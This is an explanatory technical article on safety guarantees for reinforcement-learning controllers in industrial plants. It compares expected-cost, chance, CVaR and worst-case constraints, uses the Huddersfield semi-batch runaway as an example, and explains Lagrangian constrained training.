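# Probabilistic and per-action safety guarantees for learned industrial controllers

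## Learned controllers in industrial plants

Automatic controllers run chemical reactors, distillation columns and the cooling systems of large buildings. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and the controller adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep those readings where the operators want them. In most plants, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into adjustments. A learned controller instead gets its rule from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well.

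Learned controllers already run real equipment. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that the chemical company ENEOS Materials would adopt Yokogawa's reinforcement learning algorithm at a plant after a field test of almost a year on a distillation column. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building.

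A wrong adjustment in a plant can waste energy, spoil a product or, at worst, burst a vessel. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety and stability guarantees that come with each family of learning methods. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the plant's behavior, so any guarantee has to come from something engineers add.

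### Feedback, PID and model predictive control

In feedback control, a controller repeatedly compares a measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and acts to reduce the difference. For example, if a tank of liquid should stay at 60 °C and a sensor shows that it is too warm, the controller opens a cooling valve a little further. The next measurement shows the effect, and the controller adjusts the valve again. This loop continues for as long as the plant runs.

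The usual rule for the size of the adjustment is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Write *e* for the error, meaning the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The controller then sets the valve to

u = u₀ + Kp · e + Ki · (sum of e over time) + Kd · (rate of change of e)

where u₀ is the valve position that would hold the tank steady at its setpoint. The three correction terms respond to the error now, to error that has persisted, and to error that is growing or shrinking. An engineer tunes the three gains Kp, Ki and Kd. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, note that most controllers in the chemical industry are of this type, usually with the derivative term switched off. Engineers also stack the loops: a slow outer loop watches the reactor temperature and supplies a setpoint for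 the cooling jacket, and a faster inner loop makes the jacket follow it.

The formula contains no safety limit. If the liquid must never pass 80 °C, the engineer can only tune the gains to make that unlikely. Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits directly. At every step it takes the latest measurements, uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict the effects of different input sequences, and searches for the sequence that best meets the control objective while keeping the predicted readings within their limits. It applies only the first input of that sequence, then measures again and repeats the calculation. Brandner and Lucia's version plans 15 minutes ahead, in 30 steps of 30 seconds, and recalculates at every step. Errors in the model degrade the control, and a very detailed model can make the search too slow to finish before the next input is due.

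Plants often use these methods together. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which an optimizer at the top works out the most economical course for the plant, and MPC and PID controllers below make the plant follow it. A learned controller can be added at several levels. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that tune PID loops at the bottom and others that schedule setpoints higher up. ENEOS left working PID loops alone and used its learned controller for a task that operators were still doing by hand, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored.

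### Learning to run a semi-batch reactor

In a batch reactor, operators load all the ingredients at the start and take the product out at the end. A semi-batch reactor starts with some of the ingredients, and the rest go in gradually while the reaction runs. For example, a stirred steel vessel may already hold one ingredient when a second, the reagent, enters through a feed valve. The two react and give off heat, and cold water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away.

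Gradual feeding is itself a safety measure. Waldram and Singh explain in *Inherently Safer Processing* that controlled dosing limits the energy available for a runaway, in which a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and so gets hotter and faster still. If the reagent reacts as quickly as it arrives, the feed rate sets the heat output, and closing the valve soon stops the heat. If it reacts more slowly, unreacted reagent builds up in the vessel, by an amount that varies greatly with conditions. In one reaction that Waldram and Singh measured at 40 °C, more than 70% of the reagent accumulated without a catalyst and about 30% with a few drops of one. Reagent also builds up if the vessel is too cold or the stirrer has stopped.

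Brandner and Lucia tried reinforcement learning on a simulated reactor of this kind, which turns monomer into a polymer. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms.

The *state* describes the plant at one moment. In this reactor it consists of ten quantities, including the masses of water, monomer and product in the vessel and the temperatures of the contents, the wall and the cooling water. The *action* is the set of values the controller chooses, here the feed rate and the temperatures of the two streams of water that heat or cool the reactor. The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action. Schoellig and colleagues treat "policy" and "feedback controller" as synonyms, so a PID formula is also a policy. A learned policy is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, whereas the PID formula has three. The *reward* is a score for the controller's performance. Brandner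 and Lucia gave credit for product made or time saved, and subtracted a large penalty whenever the reactor broke a limit and a further penalty for abrupt changes of input. An *episode* is one complete run, here a single batch, which ends when 99% of the monomer has reacted.

Training runs episode after episode and changes the network's numbers in whatever direction raises the expected total reward,

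J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that can give later rewards less weight, and E means the average over all the ways a run might go. The average matters for safety. If the penalty for a violation (an event in which a plant variable passes a safety limit) is finite, a policy can earn an excellent score while going badly wrong in one batch out of a thousand, because the other 999 make up for it.

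All these practice batches took place in a simulator, a computer model of the plant. Chemical plants can rarely supply enough experimental data for training, and nobody would want to run the early batches in a real plant, because the policy is still close to random.

### What the controller sets, and how often

Brandner and Lucia's controller sets flows and temperatures. At ENEOS, a learned controller took over two valves on a purification tower. Operators had been adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

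The controller in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants set more values, sending twelve every five minutes. Some were setpoints that the plant's existing controllers then worked to reach, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller (between 40 and 52 °F) or the flow through the condenser pumps. Others were the numbers of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run. The team excluded one decision, the order in which chillers start and stop, because operators could change it only every few weeks and its effects were too slow for a controller that acted every five minutes.

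In the same plants, Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on the plant's readings. They could guarantee only the constraints on actions, because the software never sends a setpoint outside the permitted range. Whether the water stays below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the state of the machinery, so the controller has to predict it, and the prediction can be wrong. Most safety limits in a plant are limits on readings, such as a reactor's temperature, and keeping the feed valve within a permitted range does not by itself keep the reactor from overheating.

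### Violations in training and violations in service

A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions, including some that turn out badly. Engineers call this exploration, and Lin and colleagues warn that its randomness poses safety risks both in training and after deployment. Bloor and colleagues distinguish safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent dangerous exploration during learning, from constrained reinforcement learning, which aims for a policy that respects the plant's limits.

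Violations during training in a simulator waste only computing time, but the simulator may differ from the plant. ENEOS and Yokogawa trained their controller on a simulator built from plant data and had engineers review its behavior. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and entered the acceptable ones by hand. The controller operated the valves directly only after this period, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active.

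Luo and colleagues had no good simulator, so their controller learned on the buildings and retrained every day on the data it had just produced. About 5% of its actions were exploratory, which at one decision every five minutes comes to about 14 experiments a day on a working cooling plant. Because the controller trained while running the plant, any violation during training was also a violation in service. The team could accept this because the facilities tolerated a small amount of violation of the limits on readings.

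A controller that was trained safely can still break limits afterwards. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 versions of a controller that set the reactor's inputs directly, and tested each on 50 simulated batches. Only 58 versions finished all 50. Of those, only two broke a limit in less than 5% of the recorded states, and the best one still did so in 1.54% of them, despite the heavy penalty in its reward. They then had the learning program choose only the numbers in a fixed operating recipe, of the kind that plant experts write, and left the rest of the control to ordinary PID loops. These controllers broke no limits in the 50 test batches. That is a large improvement, but 50 simulated batches cannot rule out a rare failure, and the controllers were tested in the same simulator they were trained in.

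### Actions that cannot be undone

If the controller of a cooling plant sets the chilled water too warm, the rooms become a little stuffy, and the controller can lower the setpoint five minutes later. Much of the operation of continuous plants can be corrected in this way. Bonvin and François (2016), in *Control and Optimization of Batch Chemical Processes*, note that suitable control can return a continuous process to the desired steady state after an upset. They add that in batch processes such as polymerization, it is often impossible to correct material that has gone off specification, and the ability to influence the outcome decreases as the batch proceeds. Their point is about product quality, but it also applies to safety.

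An action is irreversible if no available control can restore the earlier state in time to prevent the harm in question. Dosing a reagent is irreversible in this sense, because the controller can close the feed valve but cannot remove the reagent already added. The reaction eventually consumes that reagent, but it also releases the heat that makes the reagent dangerous. If the cooling fails before then, the temperature rises in proportion to the amount still unreacted, according to a bulletin from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Colder water does not always help, since it slows the reaction and leaves more reagent unreacted.

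Whether an action is reversible depends on its timing and the state of the plant, as well as on the type of action. For example, lowering a reactor's temperature setpoint is reversible on its own, but may not be if the controller then continues to feed the reactor.

*Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate* (Partington and Waldram, 2001) describes an accident at a dye works in Huddersfield, England, which relied heavily on manual control and had no learned controller. The plant had run the process for several years, at more than 100 batches a year, without incident. Operators normally fed in the reagent over about five hours, at 30 to 40 °C. On June 9, 1996, a batch overheated to 50 °C. The operators suspended the feed, cooled the vessel further than they intended, and resumed dosing at 25 °C. The temperature drifted down to about 21 °C, then climbed to 60 °C in roughly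 an hour. Shortly afterwards the vessel burst and threw its lid about 150 meters, but nobody was hurt.

Laboratory tests showed that the cold had delayed the reaction. At 50 °C, about 17% of the heat was released after the feed had ended, compared with about 80% at 30 °C. The investigators estimated that about 30% of the reagent was sitting unreacted in the plant's vessel, but concluded that this alone could not explain the explosion. Their simulation reproduced it only with an extra 34 kilowatts of heat, perhaps from a steam valve that was leaking or had been left open. The doses had removed the margin that might have absorbed a second fault, and *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the accumulated reagent as having made the reactor more vulnerable.

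When the company rebuilt the plant, it ordered a reactor with two large outlets at the bottom, so that the contents could drop into a quench tank if the temperature left its permitted range. Dumping the contents prevents an explosion but sacrifices the batch. The dose is still irreversible in the sense defined above, because dumping does not restore the earlier state.

A learned controller that set the dose on such a reactor every 30 seconds would make 600 decisions during a five-hour feed. Each dose would add too little reagent to matter much by itself. Whether the next dose is safe depends on what is already in the vessel, how warm the contents are, and whether the cooling will last until the reagent has reacted.

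This controller might have run hundreds of batches without incident, as the Huddersfield process had. It might also come with a mathematical proof that its violations, averaged over many runs, stay below a set limit, although Bloor and colleagues call such constraints "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". Both kinds of evidence describe many batches taken together, but the engineer responsible for a reactor at 25 °C, with an uncertain amount of unreacted reagent inside, still has to decide whether to allow this dose now, and on what grounds.

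## What different safety guarantees promise

Some safety guarantees for learned controllers cover many batches taken together, and others cover a single action in a single reactor. A guarantee may limit the amount of violation, limit the probability of a violation, or rule out violations entirely.

Suppose a reactor must stay below 80 °C and its controller makes T decisions in each batch. At step t, the plant is in state sₜ and the controller takes action aₜ. The nonnegative cost cₜ measures the violation at that step. It can be 1 if the reactor is over the limit and 0 otherwise. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) instead uses the size of the excess, so a reading of 95 °C has a higher cost than one of 81 °C. As before, E is the average over all possible runs, and P is the probability of an event over those runs.

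### From average limits to worst-case limits

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts guarantees into three levels. At the highest level, the system never breaks a constraint. At the middle level, it satisfies each constraint with a stated probability. The lowest level, which includes limits on expected total cost, only encourages safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives a more detailed set of formulas, and most of the formulas below follow it.

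One of the most popular limits the expected cumulative cost:

E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

Here d is the budget and γ is the discount factor. This expected-cost guarantee keeps the average amount of violation within the budget. Good batches can therefore offset one that far exceeds it. Bloor and colleagues give the example of a process that incurs a cost whenever its temperature exceeds a maximum, and note that the limit on expected cost does not prohibit individual violations. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can violate the safety limit in every run and still meet the guarantee, provided the total amount of violation stays within the budget.

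The discount factor can weaken this guarantee further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at the last of 600 steps counts about one four-hundredth as much as one at the first step. This weighting is a poor fit for a semi-batch reactor, where accumulated reagent can make later violations more dangerous. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists an alternative that weights every step equally by averaging the cost over the steps of the run.

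A limit on the expected cost at each step is the next formula:

E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every step t

The formula averages over batches separately at each step, so a quiet fourth hour can no longer make up for a bad third hour, though good batches can still make up for a bad one. The thresholds dₜ determine how strict the limit is. Wachi and colleagues show how to rewrite any cumulative limit in this form by setting dₜ to the budget that remains, on average, at step t.

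Chance constraints limit a probability instead of an amount. They come in a per-step form and a joint form:

P[sₜ is unsafe] ≤ ε for every step t

P[sₜ is unsafe at one or more steps] ≤ ε

Suppose ε is 1%. Under the per-step form, at most one batch in 100 is over the limit at any given moment. Different batches may be over at different moments, so the share that goes over at some point can be much larger than 1%. Under the joint form, at most one batch in 100 contains any violation.

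Plant owners usually want the joint form. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) makes the same argument for a car journey, where what matters is the risk of a collision anywhere on the trip. It adds that per-step limits are easier to handle, and that some MPC methods apply a joint limit only to the period they plan over. If the controller plans 15 minutes ahead, such a limit covers a small part of a five-hour feed. Both forms ignore severity, so exceeding the temperature limit by one degree for one step counts the same as a runaway.

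Almost-sure constraints set the probability of violation to zero:

P[cₜ ≤ dₜ] = 1 for every step t

At this level, per-step and joint limits are equivalent, because if each of 600 steps has zero probability of a violation, so does the whole run. Wachi and colleagues also list a cumulative version, in which the total cost of a run stays within budget with probability 1, though every run may still include a little violation. They note that policies under almost-sure limits usually earn less reward than policies under average limits.

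Sometimes no policy can meet an almost-sure constraint. Many models describe disturbances with a bell curve, which gives even enormous disturbances a tiny probability, and no controller can withstand all of them. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) gives this as a reason to accept a small probability of failure. The alternative is to put a bound on the disturbances, which leads to the worst-case constraint:

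g(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t and every sequence of disturbances in W

The function g is positive when the plant is over a limit, so here it could be the temperature minus 80 °C. W is the set of disturbances the engineers have decided to allow for, such as cooling water up to 5 °C warmer than planned. The formula contains no probabilities. The limit has to hold even if the disturbances arrive in the least favorable order.

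If the real disturbances always lie in W, a worst-case constraint is at least as strong as an almost-sure one. But the guarantee no longer applies if, for example, a pump fails and W does not include pump failures. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes the resulting trade-off. A tight bound leaves the controller more freedom, but the bound must be wide enough to cover the system's actual behavior.

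### Safe now and safe later

Even enforcing a hard limit at the current step does not make the action safe because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a state can satisfy every constraint and still make a later violation unavoidable. A cool reactor holding a lot of unreacted reagent may be in such a state, even if its temperature will still be within the limit after the next dose.

The notion of a safe set deals with this problem. A set S of states within the plant's limits is safe if

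for every state in S, some action keeps the next state in S, whatever disturbance in W occurs

A plant that starts in S can stay within its limits indefinitely, as long as the controller always picks an action that keeps the plant in S. A per-action guarantee can rely on this property, because a safety filter can check that each proposed action meets this condition before the controller takes it.

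*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of a task that needs a limit on each action. A robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Letting go anywhere else is an irreversible failure, even if the robot released every previous glass safely. The paper describes this constraint as "neither cumulative nor probabilistic", since it depends only on the state when the robot opens its hand.

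### From an average count to a probability

The order from average limits to worst-case limits is only a rough guide, because the numbers matter as well as the formula. A strict enough limit on an average also limits a probability. Let N be the number of steps in a run at which the plant is in an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues give the following chain:

P[N ≥ 1] ≤ P[s₁ is unsafe] + P[s₂ is unsafe] + … = E[N]

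The left side is the probability of any violation during the run. The derivation first uses Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The sum can overstate this probability, because it counts a run twice if the run is unsafe at two steps, but it can't understate it. Each probability in the sum equals the average of a counter that is 1 if that step is unsafe and 0 if it is not, so the sum equals the average number of unsafe steps per run.

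So if a controller produces 0.02 unsafe readings per batch on average, at most 2% of batches contain a violation. Chen and Paternain use this relation to choose a budget. Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below δ is enough to keep the probability of any violation below δ. The count must be undiscounted, because discounting can give late violations almost no weight.

A policy can meet a joint chance constraint and still exceed a budget of the same numerical value on the average number of unsafe readings. For example, a policy may violate the limit in only 2% of batches but stay over it for 100 readings each time, averaging two unsafe readings per batch. It meets a 2% joint chance constraint but exceeds a budget of 0.02 by a factor of 100. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two kinds of limit are not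 equivalent, although a suitable cost and budget can make one imply the other. An engineer who limits the average count instead of imposing the joint constraint errs on the side of safety, but may rule out acceptable policies.

### Equal averages with different consequences

The cost of a violation often depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a plant allows an average of one minute over the temperature limit per batch. Policy A exceeds the limit for one minute in every batch. Policy B stays within the limit in 99 batches out of 100 and exceeds it for 100 minutes in the remaining batch. Both policies average one minute per batch, so both meet the expected-cost limit.

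Under a 5% joint chance constraint, however, Policy A fails because every batch contains a violation, while Policy B passes because only 1% of its batches do. If the vessel can easily withstand one minute over the limit but would burst well before 100 minutes, an engineer who relied on the chance constraint would wrongly choose Policy B.

The 5% conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average number of minutes over the limit in the worst 5% of batches. For policy A, each of those batches is over by one minute, so the CVaR is 1 minute. For policy B, the worst five batches in a typical 100 include one that is over by 100 minutes and four that are within the limit, so the CVaR is 20 minutes. If the plant requires a 5% CVaR of at most one minute, only policy A meets the requirement.

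Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define it by the formula

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where α is the share of worst batches, here 0.05, and q(u) is the cost that a share u of batches does not exceed. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the same integral together with a shorter version: the average of all costs at or above the cut-off q(1 − α). The two agree when costs spread out smoothly, but not when many batches have exactly the same cost. For policy B, the cut-off is zero minutes, because more than 95% of its batches have no violation. Every batch is at or above zero, so the shorter version averages all of them and gives 1 minute instead of 20. An engineer who used it here would see no difference between the policies.

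A constraint on value at risk, a related measure, limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget. Policy A never exceeds one minute and policy B does so in 1% of batches, so both would meet a 5% limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CVaR as a conservative bound on value at risk. If the worst 5% of batches average no more than one minute, no more than 5% of batches can exceed one minute.

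| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all batches at most 1 minute | 1 minute, passes | 1 minute, passes |
| Any violation in at most 5% of batches | 100%, fails | 1%, passes |
| More than 1 minute in at most 5% of batches | 0%, passes | 1%, passes |
| Average of worst 5% at most 1 minute | 1 minute, passes | 20 minutes, fails |
| No violation in any batch | fails | fails |

Experiments have also found policies with acceptable averages and bad tails. Tetteh and Fleming tested controllers for simulated robots navigating around hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On the easiest task, a common algorithm called constrained policy optimization stayed within the budget on average, with a cost of 19, but the worst 10% of its episodes averaged 139. Most of the other controllers exceeded the budget even on average, and across three tasks the worst 10% of episodes cost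 between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Because these are robot benchmarks, the results are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in a chemical plant, but they show that a safety report should include more than the average cost.

A limit on CVaR can also allow rare, severe violations, because CVaR is still an average, taken over only the worst batches. A policy that is over the operating limit for 100 minutes in one batch of 2,000, and never in the others, has a 5% CVaR of one minute. It meets the CVaR limit that policy B failed, although its worst batch is just as bad. If 100 minutes over the operating limit would burst a vessel, the plant needs a limit on the probability of that event.

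### Small risks over many decisions

A per-step chance constraint can look very strict and still permit frequent failures. The operators at ENEOS adjusted their valves about every 15 minutes. A controller that decides at the same interval all year makes

4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040

decisions. Suppose each one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 of causing a violation, and that the decisions succeed or fail independently. The expected number of failures in a year is 35,040 / 10,000, or about 3.5. The probability of at least one is

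1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁵⁰⁴⁰ ≈ 0.97

A controller that is 99.99% reliable per decision is therefore almost certain to fail within a year.

The same calculation can start from the yearly target. If the plant can accept a 1% chance of any violation in a year, the probability p per decision must satisfy

(1 − p)³⁵⁰⁴⁰ = 0.99

which gives p ≈ 0.00000029, or about 2.9 in 10 million. That is roughly 350 times stricter than 1 in 10,000. The number of limits matters as well as the number of decisions. Luo and colleagues' cooling plants had 24 constraints on readings. With 24 limits and 35,040 decisions there are 840,960 opportunities for a violation in a year, and an equal share of the 1% comes to about 1.2 in 100 million for each.

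A total can be divided in this way even if the events depend on one another. By Boole's inequality, if the separate probabilities add up to no more than 1%, the probability of any violation is at most 1%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this rule to replace one joint constraint with many separate ones. A designer can then give more of the allowed risk to the difficult steps and less to the easy ones.

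Dependence changes how failures spread over time. Suppose the main cause of failure is a faulty sensor, which spoils 100 decisions in a row before anyone notices. The average is still 3.5 failed decisions a year, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. But the failures now arrive in about 0.035 blocks of 100 a year, so the chance of any failure in a given year drops from 97% to about 3.4%. The plant has many more years without a failure, but each block causes 25 hours of wrong decisions.

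A long period with few incidents can therefore mean either that violations are rare and isolated, or that a single fault that would cause a long series of them has not happened yet. A per-decision probability does not distinguish between these cases, so the engineers also need to know what could make many decisions fail together.

### Averages over different situations

An overall failure rate can also hide a situation in which the controller always fails. Suppose 99% of a controller's decisions take place in normal operation, and the remaining 1% during upsets, when something has pushed the plant away from its usual conditions. The controller is always safe in normal operation and always unsafe in an upset. Its overall rate of unsafe actions is

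0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

so a report could correctly state that 99% of its actions are safe. An operator who can see that the plant is in an upset would be wrong to take this as a 99% chance that the next action is safe. The relevant probability is the one for upsets, which is zero.

An overall limit on unsafe actions usefully restricts them during upsets only if it is much smaller than the share of decisions made during upsets. If that share is q and the overall rate of unsafe actions is at most ε, then the rate during upsets is at most ε/q. In the example, ε and q are both 0.01, so the bound is 100% and rules out nothing. To guarantee that at most 1% of actions during upsets are unsafe, the overall limit would have to be at most 1 in 10,000. If upsets made up only 1 in 10,000 decisions, it would have to be at most 1 in a million.

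Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, identify two flaws in limits that average over the states a run may start from. Any particular starting state may be unsafe, provided the average is acceptable, and the limit does not reveal which states those are. They add that percentile-based limits have the same weakness, since these also pool all the starting states. A better CVaR or a smaller overall chance of violation therefore does not remove the problem by itself. Their alternative limits the expected cost separately for each starting state s:

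E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … given that s₁ = s] ≤ d for every feasible s

The word "feasible" excludes states from which no policy can meet the limit. Ma and colleagues use emergency braking as an example. A car that can decelerate at no more than 5 m/s² needs 40 meters to stop from 20 m/s, so if an obstacle is 30 meters away, no controller can prevent the collision. Plants have states like this too, and it matters whether an earlier action could have kept the plant out of them.

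The limit for each state removes the averaging over starting points, but it still averages over everything that may happen afterwards. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly points out that a policy can keep its expected cost within budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. The paper proposes checking each action against a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and steps. Such a check is useful only if the cost reflects later consequences as well as the next reading, since most of the danger from an action such as dosing reagent comes later.

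At Huddersfield, the operators resumed dosing when the vessel was colder than in ordinary batches, so even an excellent average safety record over those batches would have been little evidence that the next dose was safe.

### What the probability refers to

When a guarantee contains a probability, the reader needs to know what varies. For learned controllers, there are three common sources.

Random disturbances differ from run to run, even if the engineers know exactly how the reactor behaves. The cooling water may be warmer one day and the feed slightly more concentrated another. More data improves the estimate of how often such disturbances occur but does not prevent them.

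Learning also involves chance. If the engineers had recorded different batches, or started training from different random numbers, they would have obtained a different policy. Some samples of data are misleading and may produce unsafe controllers.

Uncertainty about the model concerns fixed facts. A particular reactor removes heat at a certain rate under given conditions, but the engineers may know that rate only roughly. If they say the rate is within some range with 95% probability, they are describing their knowledge, which further measurements can improve.

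Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep these sources separate. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, their method keeps the expected cost within budget in every training episode. The 2δ bounds the probability that the guarantee fails because of bad luck in learning or in sampling models. The expected cost averages over starting states and random disturbances, while the plant's true behavior is unknown but fixed. A particular run may exceed the budget even when everything in the proof holds, because the guarantee concerns the average cost.

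A common form of guarantee combines two of the sources: "with confidence 1 − δ, the violation probability is at most ε". Written out, it is one probability inside another:

P over data samples [ P over runs [violation] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose δ is 1% and ε is 0.1%. Imagine many teams that each collect their own data from the same plant and train a controller by the same method. For at least 99% of the teams, on average, the resulting controller violates the limit in no more than one run in 1,000. The remaining controllers may be arbitrarily bad, and nothing in the guarantee tells a team whether it has one of them. Before anyone has collected the data, the probability that a controller made in this way will violate the limit in its next run is at most

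0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%. Nearly all of this comes from δ. Reducing ε to one in a million would hardly change the total, so a very small violation probability means little if the confidence behind it is only 99%.

Confidence can also fall during training. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on violations that holds throughout K policy updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ. If δ is 1 in 10,000, that probability is at least 90% for a thousand updates. This again follows from Boole's inequality, here applied to the chances of a misleading sample.

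Model uncertainty and random disturbances can pose the same risk per batch but lead to different outcomes over many batches. Suppose random disturbances give each batch an independent 1% chance of a violation. Over 100 batches, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%, and the expected number is one. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers have misjudged the reactor's cooling, and that if they have, every batch will violate the limit. The expected number over 100 batches is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no violations and a 1% chance of 100. Testing the cooling system in advance could largely settle whether the engineers have misjudged it.

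Some guarantees cover a range of possible plants without covering the actual one. In scenario optimization, engineers draw sample models from a probability distribution and choose a design that works for all of them. With high confidence, that design has only a small probability of violating the constraints on another model from the same distribution. Vignola and colleagues point out that this does not certify safety for a fixed plant that did not come from that distribution. They instead assume a known bound on how far the true plant can differ from an initial model. If they draw enough sample models, at least one is very likely to be close to the true plant, and enforcing a slightly stricter limit on every sample then covers the true plant too. They report that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee requires the full number.

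Worst-case guarantees can also depend on an unstated probability of the same kind. When engineers estimate the disturbance set W from data, the proof holds only if W contains the plant's behavior, which they can usually claim only at some confidence level. For the Huddersfield dose at 25 °C, the guarantee would depend on whether a set estimated from ordinary batches at 30 to 40 °C still covers the slower reaction.

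## Training a controller to limit average violations

Most research on safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize reward while keeping its expected cost below a positive budget, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong note in *SB-TRPO* (2025). If training succeeds, the controller has an expected-cost guarantee. Several families of algorithms are designed to achieve this, and they differ in what they guarantee about the policies produced during training.

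### The constrained training problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a budget. With a single cost, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

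choose the policy π that maximizes J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward, J_C(π) is the expected total cost with the same discounting, and d is the budget. A reactor might have one cost for excess temperature and another for excess pressure.

If there are finitely many states and the engineers know all the probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. But a reactor's temperatures and masses vary continuously, so training has to improve the policy step by step, using measurements from practice runs.

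### Putting a price on violations

The simplest approach is a fixed penalty, like the one Brandner and Lucia used, which subtracts a constant multiple of the cost from the reward. The constant is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues tried several on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

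Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They combine reward and cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ, which can't be negative, acts as the price of a unit of cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between changing the policy to raise L and changing the price to lower it. In practice, the training program goes through these steps:

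1. Run the current policy for a number of batches.
2. Average the reward and the cost over those batches.
3. Raise the price if the average cost is over budget, and lower it if the cost is under budget.
4. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus the price times the cost.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

The price update in step 3 is

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α sets how fast the price moves. Suppose the budget is one minute over the temperature limit per batch, the price is 2 per minute, and α is 0.1. If the latest batches averaged five minutes over the limit, the new price is

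2 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 2.4

Suppose also that the current policy earns a reward of 100 per batch, and that a slower policy would earn 92 with one minute over the limit. At the old penalty of 2 per minute, both score 90 (100 − 10 and 92 − 2). At the new penalty of 2.4, the current policy scores 88 and the slower one 89.6, so training moves towards the slower policy. That policy averages exactly the one minute allowed, so the penalty stays at 2.4. If the average later dropped to half a minute, the penalty would fall to 2.35.

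In theory, the penalty weight and the policy can converge, with the policy meeting the limit on average violations. Wagner and colleagues describe an early method of this type that converges to such a policy under extra assumptions, such as that every policy where training could get stuck also meets the limit. The theory does not guarantee that policies meet the limit before convergence.

These intermediate policies often do break the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why in terms of feedback control. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for violations, adds up past errors like the integral term of a PID controller. It keeps rising while average violations exceed the limit, even when they are already falling quickly, so it tends to overshoot and oscillate. Stooke and colleagues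 added the missing proportional and derivative terms, which damped the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still found oscillations and frequent violations with both the integral-only and PID versions, and reduced violations by up to 74% using a more elaborate controller to adjust the multiplier.

The penalty weight can also adjust too slowly when the controller's behavior changes suddenly. Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot stayed roughly within its violation limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its violations then rose faster than the penalty weight could increase. Starting with a very high weight of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward.

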